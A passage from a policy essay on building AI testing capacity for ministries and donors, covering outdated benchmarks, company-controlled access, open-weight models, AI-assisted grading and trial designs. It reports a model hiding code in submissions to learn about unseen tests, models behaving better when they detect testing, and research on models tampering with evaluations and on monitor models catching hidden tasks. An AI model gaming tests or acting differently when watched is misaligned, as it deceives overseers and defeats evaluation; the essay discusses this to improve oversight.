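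Replacing such a test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

Outdated tests are a bigger problem for an institute that studies the most advanced models than for a regulator that tests products, such as a health ministry testing clinic chatbots. Patients' descriptions of a stroke don't get longer as models improve, and doctors can write harder questions once every chatbot passes the old ones. The ministry will also need new methods if the chatbots start booking appointments and ordering medicines, because it will have to test what they do as well as what they say.

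Skills in experimental design, statistics and judgement stay useful longer than knowledge of particular techniques. METR still tries out a new model on a small set of tasks before running it on a separate, larger set, as a careful tester would have done years ago. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. A course taught two years earlier would probably not have covered that trick, but a graduate who had learned to read the transcripts behind surprisingly good scores could have caught it.

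Outdated skills also add to the loss from staff departures. Suppose, using invented rates, that an AI testing unit keeps 75% of its trained staff each year, and those who stay can still use 70% of what they knew the year before. After two years without new training, the unit has 0.75² × 0.7², or 28%, of its original usable knowledge. A statistics office with the same departures, but where 95% of the knowledge stays current each year, would have 51%. A donor who counted only trained staff would find 56% remaining in both places.

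Results from fields that change more slowly than AI are likely to overstate how long a one-off AI course will be useful. Donors should fund courses that spend more time on methods that last, and keep some of the money for updates afterwards.

### Permission from the company being tested

A hospital laboratory has its own samples to test, and an aviation authority can usually require airlines to admit its inspectors. But an AI tester usually has to ask the company that made a product for access to anything beyond the finished version.

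Even experienced evaluators work under tight constraints. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's standard evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A new team given ten days could easily still be fixing its software when its access ended. OpenAI gave METR more access in June, including to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

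Both companies have since invited evaluators to work in their offices. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: the interpretability company Goodfire and the model evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each group's terms.

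| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, and staff conversations that nobody has confirmed | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
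| Can the evaluator explain how this affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the promise hasn't been met. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

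Even when an evaluator has deep access, outsiders may not be able to check its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose the removal, which at least warns readers how much they have to take on trust.

None of the evaluators in these schemes is a government testing body. The UK's institute reports having priority access to top models, but it has a large technical staff to offer in return. A small ministry could train excellent testers and still get no reply when it asks a company for access. If it did get access, it might hesitate to publish a harsh report for fear of losing access to the next model. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that researchers who depend on companies' resources can feel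 this pressure even when nobody censors them.

This is the strongest reason to expect less from training in AI than in other fields, at least for testing the most advanced closed models. It applies less to a ministry buying a product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company is developing it and using it internally. But the clinics will use the finished model, so the ministry most needs to test that version.

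### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models have the opposite effect, because testing them requires no company's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A unit without any company agreement can therefore study hacking abilities that the leading closed models had about half a year earlier. At METR's doubling rate, models four to seven months behind can complete tasks about half to a quarter as long. This conversion is rough because METR's tasks cover more than cybersecurity. The delay is serious for an institute that is supposed to warn its government about a new danger before a model's release, but it hardly matters for one still learning to run tests.

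Open models are also good for training because they stay the same. A company can update or withdraw a closed model, but a course in Nairobi can download an open one and use it for the same exercise this year and next. Trainees can also remove an open model's safeguards and examine its internal workings, which they could do with a closed model only if the company agreed.

Trained evaluators still need somewhere to run the models they test. Adan and colleagues cite a 2024 UN Development Programme estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. Renting it means choosing a provider carefully. When METR tests an open model, it looks for a provider that runs the model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

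Results from an open model also don't apply to a different product. A ministry that has tested DeepSeek's answers to questions about strokes still doesn't know how a commercial chatbot with a different model and safeguards will answer the same questions. But its staff will have practised nearly every step except negotiating access, so the laboratory evidence is a reasonable guide for this part of the work.

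### Using AI to test AI

AI tools could let a small team do more. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced software developers down, but its newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up considerably. METR could no longer measure the gain reliably, partly because some developers refused to take part or withheld work they expected AI to speed up, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. However, these findings are about software development, and writing code is only part of an AI tester's job.

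In the earlier staffing example, a unit that needed eight people and lost a quarter of its staff each year failed in year 5. If AI tools let four people do the same work, the unit would fail in year 7. The smaller team would also be more fragile, since one resignation would remove a quarter of its staff.

Tools can help with checking too. One METR evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, each a record of a model working on a task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A team of three could copy this method, but it would also have to look for cheating that the tools missed. If a tester reads 50 unflagged runs chosen at random and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)), which would mean more than 50 cases among 900 unflagged runs.

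AI tools are weaker at deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so this weakness may not last. For now, a ministry needs people who can work out how a chatbot might harm a patient.

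Relying on one model to check another is also risky. METR gave models a hidden task alongside their main one and asked a second model to spot it. The detection rate depended on the two models' relative strength, so a ministry can't assume that an old, free checking tool will work on a new model. METR also reports that models typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, and it has begun to study whether models could tamper with evaluations.

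A ministry can reduce this dependence by choosing an automatic marker from a different company from the one that made the chatbot. The doctors who check the marker should mark their sample before they see the automatic scores. Trainees should mark answers by hand before they learn to automate the job, or they may not notice when the marker makes mistakes. METR's staff are specialists who would probably notice, so their success with these tools is weak evidence that a new team would succeed with them. AI makes a small unit more practical, but it also makes it easier to produce impressive reports that nobody in the unit fully understands.

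### A test of whether the capacity has lasted

A donor could test this with a stricter version of the earlier before-and-after exercise, in which a team reports on one risk in an unfamiliar model. An outside organiser would set the task two years after the funding ends, and the unit would have to plan, run, score and report the evaluation without advice. It would also have to find its own computing power, because a free supply from the organiser would hide one of the unit's most likely weaknesses.

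A recent open-weight model suits this test best, since no company can refuse access to it or change it during the test. The UK institute needed one to two weeks for a light evaluation, so six weeks seems fair for a small team with other work. Staff should be free to use AI tools, as they would in a real job, but should also mark 50 answers by hand.

In proficiency testing for medical laboratories, the organiser already knows the right results. Nobody knows the true score of a new AI model, so an experienced institute would have to test the same model to provide a reference result. For one part of the exercise, the institute and the team being assessed could draw questions at random from the same large bank.

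Suppose the unit finds that the model handles 80% of 200 questions correctly, and the reference laboratory gets 86% on 400. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/400), or 3.3 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to 6.5 points, so the two results are compatible. If the unit had used only 50 questions, that limit would have been nearly 12 points. A small sample therefore makes careless work more likely to pass, so the organiser should set a minimum number of questions.

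The reference laboratory can also be wrong, especially in a language that its own staff don't speak. One solution is for the organiser to plant known faults, such as an automatic marker that rejects correct answers in Swahili slang, and count how many the unit finds. In another part of the test, the unit would write its own questions, and doctors and native speakers would judge them without knowing who wrote them.

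The organiser should also record how the unit did the work:

| What to record | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Staff in permanent posts, including some hired after the funding ended | A visiting expert, or the last remaining trainee |
| Whose computers they used | The unit's own, or rented ones with a contract for next year | Free credit from the company that made the model |
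| Whose budget paid | The ministry's regular budget | The last of the donor's money |
| Who used the result | An official who made a decision with it | Nobody outside the unit |

These answers should stay separate rather than be combined into one score. Adan and colleagues treat the freedom to publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time as different conditions, all necessary for independent evaluation. An organisation that spent the last of its donor funding on an excellent report would meet only some of them, because it would lack the means to continue.

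An exercise can show whether anyone uses the unit's results only if there is a real decision to make. The organiser could pick a model that the ministry is thinking of buying, or ask what happened after the unit's last real evaluation. A few weeks' notice is enough, and more would let the ministry borrow staff from elsewhere.

### What twelve units can show

Passing the test would show that a unit can do the work, but the unit might have learned how without the donor's course. To find out what the training added, a donor could train six of twelve similar units, chosen by lottery. All twelve would need salaried posts and a computing budget, or the comparison would mix the effect of the training with the effect of the money. All twelve should also know that they will be tested, because expecting a test may itself keep a unit working.

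With six units in each group, the smallest effect that the donor would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 1.6 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/6), by the formula used earlier for the Pakistani trial). An effect that large would put the average trained unit ahead of about 95% of untrained ones. Correcting for the small number of units raises the smallest detectable effect to about 1.8 standard deviations.

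Training rarely has effects of that size. The econometrics course in Pakistan raised individuals' exam scores by 0.8 standard deviations, and an effect on a whole institution years later would probably be smaller. A trial with twelve units would detect even an effect of 0.8 only about one time in four, and detecting it reliably would take about 25 units in each group. The international network of government testing bodies has ten members, so a donor would have to include regulators and ministries to reach that number.

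Scoring each unit as pass or fail doesn't solve the problem. Even a seemingly clear success, with four of the six trained units passing and none of the others, would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If training made no difference, all four passes would still fall in the same group about 6% of the time.

Staggered starts can help. All twelve units get the training, but a lottery decides whether each begins in the first, second or third year. The donor can then compare each unit with its own earlier results and with units still waiting. These comparisons let the donor separate the effect of the training from general changes, such as better AI tools. Governments may find this easier to accept because every unit eventually gets the training.

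When training is phased in by group, the untrained comparison disappears once the last group starts. If a course lasts one year and the test comes two years after it ends, the last group would have to wait at least three years to start training, and few ministries would agree to that. With a shorter delay, evaluators can still learn whether training creates capacity, but they get much weaker evidence on whether the capacity lasts.

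Repeated measurement also helps, by averaging out day-to-day variation in a unit's performance. How much it helps depends on how strongly a unit's results correlate from one test to the next. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two tests of the same unit, with six units in each group and no small-sample correction.

| Tests of each unit | Smallest effect the trial would reliably detect |
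|---|---|
| One after training | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Four after training | 1.3 |
| One before and one after | 1.4 |
| One before and four after | 1.0 |

Even the best of these plans would miss an effect of 0.8 nearly 40% of the time. The test before training adds nothing if none of the units exists yet, because they would all score zero. Four tests after training measure a unit's average performance, so a unit that starts well and then collapses could score the same as one that improves slowly. A donor should therefore publish each unit's results year by year, along with who was working there at the time.
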